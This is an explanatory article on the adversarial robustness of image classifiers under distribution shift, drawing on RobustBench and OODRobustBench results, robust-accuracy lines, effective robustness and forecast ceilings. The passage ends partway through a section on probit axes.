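# Adversarial robustness under distribution shift: does robust accuracy on shifted data follow robust accuracy on the original data?

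## Robust accuracy, distribution shift and what it means to be on the line

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make it fail. For image classifiers, researchers have measured it mostly on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Outside the laboratory, classifiers also receive pictures that differ from the training set, such as pictures taken with a new camera or through fog, or drawings when the training set held photographs. A model that resists attacks on the original pictures may not resist them on the changed ones, so researchers have scored many models on both kinds of picture and checked how closely one score follows the other.

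### Attacks, threat models and adversarial training

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier *f* computes a score for each class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the classifier mislabels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, writes the change as a vector δ added to the image *x*. The attack succeeds when *f* gives *x* + δ a label other than the true label *y*, provided that δ belongs to a set Δ of permitted changes, called the threat model.

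Most work uses one of two threat models, which both cap the size of δ at some number ε but measure size differently. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual CIFAR-10 limit is 0.5. The attacker can put all of this change into one colour value or spread it evenly over all 3,072, which changes each by only about 2.3/255. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. Researchers choose these limits so that the true label should stay the same.

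Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation δ in Δ. Since Δ includes leaving the image unchanged, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under the ℓ∞ limit.

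Nobody can check every δ, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a δ that fools the model, and a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. Croce and colleagues describe one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, lowered that figure to 18.5%, and one of the four run with more restarts lowered it to 7.4%.

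Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss *L* small on the training images, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's score for the true label falls. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, looks for weights that make the loss small at the worst permitted change to each image:

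$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack on an image *x* with label *y*, drawn from the training distribution *D*. In practice, projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD computes the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss, takes a small step that way, moves δ back into Δ if it has left, and repeats. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary training data. In 2021 the best RobustBench entries were still variants of this method that added extra data, early stopping or averaged weights.

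### Test images from another source

Test data is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it has the same classes but comes from another source or has been corrupted. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024), a benchmark of 706 models, separates two kinds of shift between training and testing. In a dataset shift, the images change but the attack is the same one used in training. In a threat shift, the images stay in-distribution but the attack changes, for instance by using a larger ε or recolouring the image.

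Dataset shifts come in two families. Synthetic shifts start from the existing test images and degrade them. The common set, from work by Hendrycks and Dietterich in 2019, has 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, impulse and shot
- blur: motion, defocus, glass and zoom
- weather: fog, snow and frost
- digital: brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

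Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of the test set. The CIFAR-10 version is called CIFAR-10-C. Benchmarks usually average over the severities, which can hide how the comparison between two models changes with severity. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another at a given severity may disappear when the same shift gets slightly stronger.

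Natural shifts use images that nobody has processed for the test. Some of these datasets differ from the original data more than others.

| Test set | Stands in for | Origin of the images | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | New pictures from TinyImages, the collection behind CIFAR-10 itself | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10 | A second new sample from TinyImages | 2,000 (test part) |
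| CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR-10's resolution | 70,000 (ImageNet part) |
| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | A repeat of ImageNet's collection with entirely new pictures, ten per class | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 classes | 30,000 |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Web pictures from 200 classes, kept only where a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer network) chose the wrong label | 7,500 |
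| ObjectNet | ImageNet | Photographs of objects with randomised background, rotation and viewpoint | 17,200 (classes shared with ImageNet) |

Li and colleagues added an eighth set, CIFAR10-R, by shrinking ImageNet-R pictures to CIFAR-10's size; it covers eight of the ten classes.

A lower score on a new test set might only mean that its pictures are harder or its labels worse. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, guarded against this by choosing natural test sets whose labels people had reviewed. They also cite an experiment in which people did about as well on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet, so the models' lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2 reflects a weakness in the models.

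Natural and artificial shifts need separate scores, because doing well on one does not ensure that a model does well on the other. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compares how much of its ImageNet accuracy each model kept under shift. One of the models was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. The largest version tested kept about 94% of its ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts and about 68% on artificial ones. The comparison did not include adversarial attacks.

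### The line for clean accuracy

Researchers compare ID and OOD accuracy by plotting each model as a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, and fitting a straight line through the dots. The slope is the number of percentage points of OOD accuracy gained per percentage point of ID accuracy, and the intercept is the line's value at 0% ID accuracy. With a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −10, a model with 80% ID accuracy should score 62% OOD, and a model with 90% should score 71%.

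R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line explains. If the OOD scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points and their distances from the line have a standard deviation of 2 points, R² is 1 − 2²/10² = 0.96. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same 2-point scatter would give an R² of 0.75. R² therefore depends on which models are included in the fit as well as on how close they are to the line, and a group that includes some very poor models tends to have a high R². A high R² also doesn't mean that accuracy falls only slightly under the shift. If every model's OOD accuracy were exactly 20 points below its ID accuracy, R² would still be 1.

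In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made the broadest early study of such lines for clean accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours, random forests and kernel machines to convolutional networks and vision transformers, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. On many shifts the dots fell almost exactly on a line. R² was 0.995 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1 (1,060 models), 0.996 for ImageNet against ImageNet-V2 (219 models), 0.991 for CINIC-10, 0.990 for the fog corruption and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training length or number of training images moved its dot along the line.

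These fits use transformed axes. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, but a sloped straight line eventually leaves that range. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced each accuracy *a* by its probit Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84.1% is 1 and that of 97.7% is 2, and it grows without limit as accuracy nears 100%. The trends were much straighter on these axes, or on the similar logit axes, than on raw percentages.

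A line that is straight on probit axes has a changing slope in raw percentages. For example, a probit line with slope 0.8 and intercept −0.3 maps ID accuracies of 50%, 84% and 97.7% to OOD accuracies of 38%, 69% and 90%. The first 34 points of ID improvement therefore bring 31 points OOD, and the next 14 bring 21. Forecasts for near-perfect models also depend on the axes, because any rising probit line reaches 100% OOD accuracy when ID accuracy reaches 100%, whereas a line through raw percentages can stop far short of that. Li and colleagues fitted raw percentages, so their slopes are easy to read but hard to compare with those of Miller and colleagues.

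Under some shifts, the models' accuracies did not fall close to a line. Camelyon17 is a two-class task, tumour or no tumour, on tissue slides from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new one, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Several CIFAR-10-C corruptions also gave a poor fit. Gaussian noise was among the worst, with an R² of 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel. Following a simple Gaussian model of theirs, Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose to 0.93.

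Pretraining on other data can also take models off the line. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without any CIFAR-10 training followed a different line, closer to the diagonal, while ImageNet models further trained on CIFAR-10 returned to the common line. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where models that do better on the original data do worse on the new data. A clean line appears only for particular pairs of datasets and groups of models, so researchers have to check for it each time.

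The way a test set is built can bend the line, as ImageNet-A shows. It contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. They fitted two lines that meet at the ResNet-50.

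### Distance from the line

Once there is a line, a model's distance from it becomes a measurement of its own. Taori and colleagues motivate this with two models. The first scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one; the second scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, but it also loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate resistance to the shift from general accuracy, they define effective robustness as

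$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the ID accuracy. They fitted β to 78 standard ImageNet models, with no special training for robustness, on logit axes. If β were 68% for the first model of the pair and 79% for the second, their effective robustness would be +7 and −3 points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

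An intervention can lower a model's accuracy on both the original and the shifted data and still leave it above the line, so positive effective robustness does not make a model better to use. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the intervention brings. On a video test that scores the worst frame in a short sequence, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Those with a ResNet-50 design had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy under the shift than their original accuracy predicted, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better.

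Adversarial effective robustness (AER) is the same subtraction with robust accuracy in both places. Li and colleagues introduced it and list its values for CIFAR-10 models under dataset shift, with an OOD score that weights natural shifts and corruptions equally. The line implied by those values has a slope of about 0.71 and an intercept of about −5 points. A ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of the ResNet-50) with standard PGD adversarial training has an ID robust accuracy of 49.4%. The line predicts 30.0% OOD and the model reaches 30.2%, so its AER is +0.2. A second ResNet-18, trained with an added penalty called variation regularisation, has a slightly lower ID robust accuracy of 48.9% but reaches 31.4% OOD, for an AER of +1.7.

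Robust accuracy can't be negative, so the line, with its intercept of −5, only summarises the range where the models lie. AER also depends on which models were used to fit the line, and a different group would give a different zero. As with effective robustness, a model can have a high AER and a poor OOD score. One model on the list, trained against attacks on colour alone, has an AER of +2.6 and an OOD robust accuracy of 3.4%.

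### Why a clean line does not give a robust one

Even if clean accuracy on shifted images follows clean accuracy on the original ones, robust accuracy need not do the same. That would follow if a model's clean accuracy determined its robust accuracy in the same way on both sets of images, but clean accuracy does not do this. The clean line gives only an upper bound on OOD robust accuracy, which cannot exceed OOD clean accuracy but can take any value below it.

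Trained models with higher robust accuracy often have lower clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 model with high ℓ∞ robustness still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than a model with standard training, although extra training data reduced the gap. The colour-trained model has a clean accuracy of 93.4%, ten points above that of the PGD-trained ResNet-18, but its robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is only 8.5%, against 49.4%. On shifted images, it again has higher clean accuracy (78.0% against 64.6%) and much lower robust accuracy (3.4% against 30.2%). The clean line could have predicted which model would have higher clean accuracy on shifted images, but not which would have higher robust accuracy.

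The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is a tendency, and some of the strongest models beat weaker ones on both. The argument depends only on clean accuracy being a poor predictor of robust accuracy. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between ID clean accuracy and OOD robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a weak one on ImageNet.

Another reason to doubt that robust accuracy on shifted data follows robust accuracy on the original data is that the attacker knows the model and computes a new δ for each one. Every model is tested on the same images in a clean test, but no two are tested on quite the same images in a robust test. Miller and colleagues noted that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can become highly non-linear when someone who knows the models chooses the shift. They compared this to how models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely under attack.

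So researchers had to test separately whether robust accuracy follows a line. Croce and colleagues found the first signs that it does when they attacked their leaderboard models on shifted versions of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on the shifted data had a clear positive correlation with robust accuracy on the original data. Li and colleagues report that this evidence came from 39 models, all ResNets or Wide ResNets, on three shifts.

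## Benchmark evidence: how much robust accuracy falls on shifted data

Tests on 39 models and three shifts could suggest a trend, but were too few to establish how much robust accuracy models usually lose on shifted images, or which images reduce it most. Li and colleagues built OODRobustBench to measure both on a larger scale. They attacked each of 706 models on its original test set and on 79 shifted ones, then ran six attacks not used in training on the original set. This made 86 tests per model, or about 60,700 in total. On the project's website, they contrast this with the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses only the original test sets and the attack from training. They posted a preprint in October 2023 and presented the final version in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The newest models on the OODRobustBench leaderboard are from 2023.

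The study is observational. Li and colleagues measured models they had collected and others they had trained, but for the overall figures they did not vary one factor at a time. The average falls in robust accuracy therefore describe this collection of models, and a difference between two groups of models could come from any of the ways the groups differ.

### The 706 models

Almost all the models had adversarial training, and most learned from CIFAR-10:

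- 396 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255
- 239 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks of 0.5
- 56 ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255
- 10 CIFAR-10 models trained against attacks that neither norm describes, such as recolouring
- 5 CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand corruptions

Li and colleagues took 103 models from RobustBench and 84 from other published work, and trained the remaining 519 themselves on CIFAR-10. For these they used 20 convolutional designs, from older ones such as VGG to the more recent ConvMixer, and trained each in up to 15 ways per threat model. They varied the batch size, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the training method. The methods were PGD training, TRADES (which penalises a model when an attack changes its output) and a variant of each.

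Nearly three-quarters of the collection comes from one team that trained models on a grid of similar recipes. These models are usually weaker than the public ones, whose developers tuned them more carefully, and they use less varied training methods. Li and colleagues removed some of them for being too weak. In the preprint, they dropped every model whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110 points, which left 557 models. The ImageNet models, by contrast, all come from public sources.

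### How a model gets its score

Li and colleagues computed robust accuracy separately on each of the 79 shifted test sets, which are the four natural sets and the 75 corrupted copies. They then averaged within each family and gave the two families equal weight:

$$R_{\mathrm{ood}}(f)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{75}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\sum_{j=1}^{5}R_{i,j}(f)+\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}R_{k}(f)\right)$$

Here $R_{i,j}(f)$ is the robust accuracy of model *f* on corruption *i* at severity *j*, and $R_k(f)$ is its robust accuracy on natural set *k*. Shifted clean accuracy was computed the same way.

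Under this formula, each natural set has a weight of 1/8 and each corruption, over all its severities, a weight of 1/30. One natural set therefore counts almost four times as much as one corruption. Without the equal split, the 75 corrupted copies would far outweigh the four natural sets, but with it, a single unusual natural set can change the total substantially.

Averaging over severities can also hide changes in ranking, as the results in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* suggest. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports such changes among more than 40 ImageNet classifiers as shifts such as snow gradually increase. Neither result concerns accuracy under attack, but there is no obvious reason why rankings under attack would not change too. Two models with the same average in OODRobustBench may differ at the strongest severity.

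To save time, Li and colleagues attacked at most 10,000 images from each shifted CIFAR-10 set and at most 5,000 from each shifted ImageNet set. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 have only 2,000 test images each, so a robust accuracy near 50% on either has a standard error of about 1.1 points. This error matters less when comparing models, because all models are tested on the same images, and even less when averaging over many sets.

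### The attack and how far to trust it

Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack, because AutoAttack would have been too slow for this many tests. MM5 is a minimum-margin attack, which looks for the permitted change to the input that most lowers the true class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes.

To check that the faster attack does not miss many adversarial examples, Li and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack on the RobustBench models. The robust accuracies under the two attacks differed by 0.16 points on average, and generally by less than half a point. For two models with larger gaps, they switched to MM+, a stronger version of the faster attack, which gave results close to AutoAttack's.

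An error of 0.16 points is tiny compared with the falls in robust accuracy that the benchmark found. But the check used only original images and public models, so the error could be larger on shifted images or on the models that Li and colleagues trained. If MM5 missed more adversarial examples on shifted images than on original ones, the true falls would be larger than the published ones.

### The average falls and the worst shifts

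Robust accuracy fell under dataset shift by an average of 18 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, 20 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 27 points for the ImageNet models. The preprint's introduction gives 18, 31 and 24 points, but those averages also include the threat shifts.

Li and colleagues report these falls with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, and the relative loss is larger. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the line from the previous section (slope about 0.71, intercept about −5) implies that a model whose robust accuracy falls by 18 points has an ID robust accuracy of about 45%. Its robust accuracy on shifted images would be about 27%, a relative loss of two-fifths.

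The average covers very different shifts. For CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the published average falls include these:

| Shift | Average fall in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10-R (paintings and other renditions) | 38 |
| Contrast | 32 |
| Fog | 30 |
| Impulse noise | 12 |
| Gaussian noise | 9 |
| Shot noise | 8 |

A model with 45% robust accuracy on the original data would have 7% on CIFAR10-R and 36% under Gaussian noise if its accuracy fell by the average amount for each shift.

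CIFAR10-R also shows how much the weighting matters. With a weight of 1/8, its 38-point fall contributes almost 5 of the 18 points in the average. Contrast and fog, whose falls are nearly as large, contribute about one point each because their weights are smaller. Shrinking CIFAR10-R's pictures to CIFAR-10's size can also remove details that even a person would need to recognise a drawing, so some of the 38 points may reflect pictures that are harder to classify rather than a change of style that a better model could handle.

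Individual models also differed widely from these averages under most shifts, so the figures of 18, 20 and 27 are useful for judging the size of the problem but are poor estimates for any one model.

The ImageNet models classify images into 1,000 classes, were tested with a different attack limit and on different natural sets, and come from a different selection of developers. Any of these differences could account for the nine-point gap between 18 and 27, so the gap does not show that adversarial training on ImageNet generalises worse in itself.

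### The leaderboard

The benchmark's leaderboard shows how much accuracy falls for each model. In the table below, WRN-70-16 is a Wide ResNet with 70 layers, each 16 times the usual width. Swin-L, ViT-B and XCiT-L12 are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. The one-step model was trained with a form of adversarial training that uses less compute, with a single attack step per image. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

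| Model | Training | Clean accuracy, ID → shifted (%) | Robust accuracy, ID → shifted (%) | Points of robust accuracy lost | Share of robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.3 → 76.0 | 70.8 → 44.5 | 26.3 | 63% |
| One-step model | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 83.3 → 65.0 | 43.3 → 25.4 | 18.0 | 59% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.5 → 80.0 | 85.0 → 60.8 | 24.1 | 72% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.9 → 45.8 | 59.8 → 23.6 | 36.2 | 39% |
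| ViT-B | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.0 → 42.4 | 48.3 → 20.4 | 27.9 | 42% |
| XCiT-L12 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.8 → 38.1 | 47.9 → 15.8 | 32.0 | 33% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 65.0 → 28.4 | 32.0 → 9.2 | 22.8 | 29% |

The models with the highest robust accuracy on the original images also have the highest robust accuracy on shifted ones, but their accuracy there is low. Swin-L was the most robust ImageNet model in the benchmark, yet on an average shifted set, an attacker could make it fail on more than three-quarters of the images.

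Li and colleagues point out that models with higher ID robust accuracy lose more under shift, and they call this diminishing returns. The WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ attacks does lose more points than the one-step model (26 versus 18), but it starts with more and keeps a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy. Swin-L keeps a clearly larger share than the ResNet-50. The WRN-70-16 scores 27 points higher than the one-step model on the original images and 19 points higher on the shifted ones, so each extra point on the original images comes with less than one extra point under shift. These two models alone do not show that this gain shrinks as models improve.

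Small differences in robust accuracy on the original images predict very little about robust accuracy on shifted images. Five of the leading CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models have robust accuracies between 66.0% and 67.8% on the original images. On shifted images, all five are between 42.3% and 42.8%, and the model that was best on the original images ranks fourth. Models with similar robust accuracy on the original images can also differ more on shifted ones. ViT-B and XCiT-L12 are within half a point of each other on ImageNet, but ViT-B is 4.6 points higher on the shifted sets.

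The leaderboard also includes two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist corruptions rather than attacks. The better of them classifies 83.5% of shifted images correctly without an attack, compared with 76.0% for the ℓ∞ WRN-70-16. Under attack, it classifies only 1.0% of the original images and 0.5% of the shifted ones correctly. Its robust accuracy falls by just half a point because it was already close to zero on the original data. This model shows that resistance to corruptions does not ensure resistance to attacks.

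### Lost accuracy and lost resistance

A model fails on an attacked image either because it would misclassify the image even without the attack or because the attack changes a correct answer to a wrong one. A fall in robust accuracy can come from more failures of either kind, and the published averages are enough to estimate roughly how much each kind contributes.

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. On original ImageNet images, Swin-L has 78.9% clean accuracy and 59.8% robust accuracy, so 76% of its correctly classified images stay correct under attack. On shifted images, clean accuracy is 45.8% and robust accuracy is 23.6%, so the share is 52%. Swin-L's robust accuracy is lower on shifted images because it classifies fewer of them correctly and because attacks succeed on a larger share of those.

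The total loss splits as follows:

$$R_{\mathrm{ID}}-R_{\mathrm{OOD}}=(A_{\mathrm{ID}}-A_{\mathrm{OOD}})\,s_{\mathrm{ID}}+A_{\mathrm{OOD}}\,(s_{\mathrm{ID}}-s_{\mathrm{OOD}})$$

The first term is the robust accuracy the model would lose if its clean accuracy fell but its resistance stayed the same. The second is the further loss from weaker resistance. For Swin-L, the first term is 33.1 × 0.76, or about 25 points, and the second is 45.8 × 0.24, or about 11, for a total loss of 36 points. For the WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, *s* falls from 76% to 59%, and each term accounts for about 13 of the 26 points lost.

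The split of the loss between clean accuracy and resistance depends on which is lowered first, and either order is equally valid. If resistance is lowered first, while clean accuracy is still high, the drop in resistance affects more images and accounts for a larger share of the loss. The table gives both orders, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Share of correct answers that survive the attack, ID → shifted | Points lost to clean accuracy and to weaker resistance, accuracy first | The same, resistance first |
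|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (ImageNet) | 76% → 51% | 25 and 11 | 17 and 19 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 49% → 32% | 18 and 5 | 12 and 11 |
| WRN-70-16 (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞) | 76% → 59% | 13 and 13 | 10 and 16 |
| One-step model (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞) | 52% → 39% | 10 and 8 | 7 and 11 |

The same numbers can be used to estimate robust accuracy on shifted images if only clean accuracy or only resistance returned to its original level. This comparison doesn't require choosing an order. Swin-L would reach about 41% with its original clean accuracy and about 35% with its original resistance, so restoring clean accuracy would help it more. The WRN-70-16 would reach about 55% with its original clean accuracy and about 58% with its original resistance, so restoring resistance would help it slightly more.

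Much of the ImageNet models' loss in robust accuracy, then, occurs because they misclassify more than half of the shifted images even without an attack. Methods that raise ordinary accuracy on shifted images should raise robust accuracy too, provided that they don't change how well the models resist attacks. Even with such methods, Swin-L would remain almost 20 points below its original robust accuracy.

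The split is only a rough guide. The shifted figures are averages over 79 test sets, and a share computed from two averages need not equal the average of the 79 shares. The split could also differ between corruptions, with nearly all of the loss coming from clean accuracy under fog and from resistance under another corruption. The calculation doesn't identify causes either. A shift can move an image closer to the point where the model changes its answer without reaching it. The model still classifies the image correctly in the clean test, but a smaller attack is enough to change its answer. In that case, both kinds of loss would have a single cause, the shift's effect on the model's confidence.

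### Sudden collapses under noise

Noise is one of the mildest shifts on average, but it produced the most extreme failures in the benchmark. One model, a WRN-28-10 trained with extra synthetic images, was strong on the original images, with a robust accuracy of 61.0%. Its robust accuracy fell to about 15% under Gaussian noise, a loss of 46 points compared with an average of 9. It lost 43 points under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, against averages of 12 and 8. Its developers, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, had used helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which adds specially labelled images to the training to reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

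These three noise corruptions are enough to explain the HAT model's poor overall score. Its losses under them exceed the average losses by 31, 37 and 30 points. Each corruption has a weight of 1/30 in the overall shifted score, so the excess lowers that score by about 3.3 points. With average losses under noise, the model would have scored about 38.4% instead of its published 35.1%. Another leaderboard model with nearly the same ID robust accuracy (60.1%) scores 38.2%. In the ranking that combines dataset and threat shifts, the HAT model drops to 57th place, from 22nd on the original data.

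The HAT model's clean accuracy gives little sign of the collapse in its robust accuracy under noise. It averages 69.5% on shifted images, against 69.8% for the model with nearly the same ID robust accuracy, and the two models' clean accuracies are also almost equal on the original images. If the HAT model's clean accuracy had collapsed under noise too, its average should have been about three points below the other model's, unless it did unusually well on other shifts. This suggests that it still recognises most noisy images but no longer resists attacks on them. Testing it separately for robust accuracy on the original images and clean accuracy on noisy ones would probably have missed this failure.

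The HAT method does not seem to be the cause, because RobustBench has three other HAT models, including a ResNet-18 that also used extra synthetic images, and none of them collapses. Li and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to this implementation or training run, but they do not know what caused it.

Li and colleagues did find related drops that recur more regularly. Models trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two schemes that alter the training images to add variety, consistently lost unusual amounts of robust accuracy under noise, unlike models trained with the other schemes in the comparison. Li and colleagues suspect some image transformation that only AutoAugment and IDBH use, but they have not isolated it. A training recipe for vision transformers by Debenedetti and colleagues led to similar but milder drops under Gaussian and shot noise. That recipe combines many techniques,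 so the cause is even harder to identify. XCiT-L12 was trained with the same recipe, and sensitivity to noise may partly explain why it trails ViT-B on shifted ImageNet images.

All these collapses occurred among the public models, and none among the 519 models of varied design that Li and colleagues trained themselves. A benchmark of only such models would have made noise look harmless, and a new training method could cause a failure that nobody has seen before. The average fall is therefore a weak guarantee of how a model will perform if it was trained differently from the models in that average.

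### Conditions that the benchmark leaves out

Every dataset-shift result uses only the attack limit from the model's training. Li and colleagues tried larger limits and other kinds of attack, but only on the original images. The benchmark therefore has no results for shifted images combined with an unfamiliar attack, although a real attacker could use both. Robust accuracy could also fall by a different amount than the published results show if the limit were smaller or larger.

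Of the 706 models, 650 classify the very small images in CIFAR-10, and only 56 classify ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet results are closer to practical use, but they come from few models, many of which are variants of a few designs from the same few teams.

A low score on ImageNet-A partly reflects how its makers chose the pictures, but this has a limited effect on the overall figures. Even if Swin-L had no robust accuracy on ImageNet-A, that set would account for only one-eighth of 59.8 points, or about 7.5 points, of its 36-point fall. The other shifts would still account for at least 28 points.

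Li and colleagues also left out defences that randomise their predictions or adjust the image or the model at test time. These are hard to evaluate with a standard attack, which may fail where a better-informed attacker could succeed. Croce and colleagues address a similar difficulty on RobustBench by inviting outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. Nobody could design such attacks by hand for 706 models on 79 shifted sets. The published falls in robust accuracy therefore apply to fixed classifiers under one strong, general-purpose attack, and the excluded defences might lose more or less.

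## Extrapolation: what the line predicts for more robust models

Li and colleagues also fitted straight lines relating the models' robust accuracy on shifted images to their robust accuracy on the original ones, and such lines give forecasts for future models. They extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images, and concluded that existing methods are unlikely ever to reach high robust accuracy on shifted images. Their forecast assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the models used to fit it. It also assumes that 100% robust accuracy is a meaningful end point, which later work on CIFAR-10 gives reasons to doubt.

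### The predicted ceilings

The ceiling for a group of models is the height of its line at 100% ID robust accuracy:

$$\text{ceiling} = \text{slope}\times 100 + \text{intercept}$$

The AER values from Li and colleagues imply a line with a slope of about 0.713 and an intercept of about −5.2 for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models. The ceiling for robust accuracy on shifted data is therefore 66% (71.3 − 5.2), reached when robust accuracy on the original data is 100%. For ImageNet, the implied slope is about 0.486 and the intercept is −5.8, so the ceiling is 43%.

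The last column of the table comes from a separate line fitted to only the ten models with the highest ID robust accuracy in each group.

| Models | Most robust model, ID → shifted (%) | Published ceiling (%) | Ceiling from the ten most robust models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 70.7 → 44.4 | 66 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 85.0 → 60.8 | 71 | 73 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.8 → 23.6 | 43 | 46 |

The ceilings are low because the slopes are low. On ImageNet, each extra point of ID robust accuracy adds about half a point on the shifted sets, and far less under some shifts. The slope for fog is roughly 0.1, so even raising ID robust accuracy from the best model's 59.8% to 100% would add only about four points to robust accuracy in fog. Ceilings for individual shifts range from nearly 0 to 100%, and Li and colleagues cap them at 100% because a steep line can exceed it. The slopes and ceilings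 for clean accuracy are much higher.

The term "upper limit" in the benchmark paper is stronger than the calculation justifies. A regression line gives the expected score of a typical model, and some models score above it. Most of the well-trained models with a published AER are within two points of the line, so the limit is better read as a forecast with some scatter around it. The forecast also assumes that future gains come from methods like those in the collection. A new method that moved models off the line would change it.

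### How far the line extends beyond the data

Reaching 100% requires extending the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ line 29 points past the most robust model, the ImageNet line 40 points, and the ℓ2 line 15 points.

The choice of models matters when extrapolating this far, and for several shifts the correlation is weaker without the less robust models. The calculation with the ten most robust models is a rough check on this. It lowers the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ceiling by five points and raises the other two by two or three. The standard errors of these three estimates are about 4 points for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, 1 for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and 2 for ImageNet, so none of the differences is large. But these standard errors assume that the relation is linear, and don't account for the error in the estimates if it curves.

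The line must bend at the low end, because robust accuracy can't be negative. It could stay straight at the high end, since a model could in principle resist every attack on photographs and still fail on drawings. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on the scale used to draw the line.

### Raw percentages and probit axes

The 66% ceiling comes partly from fitting the line to raw percentages. On the probit axes that Miller and colleagues used for clean accuracy, a line fitted to the same models would have a ceiling of 100% for any positive slope.

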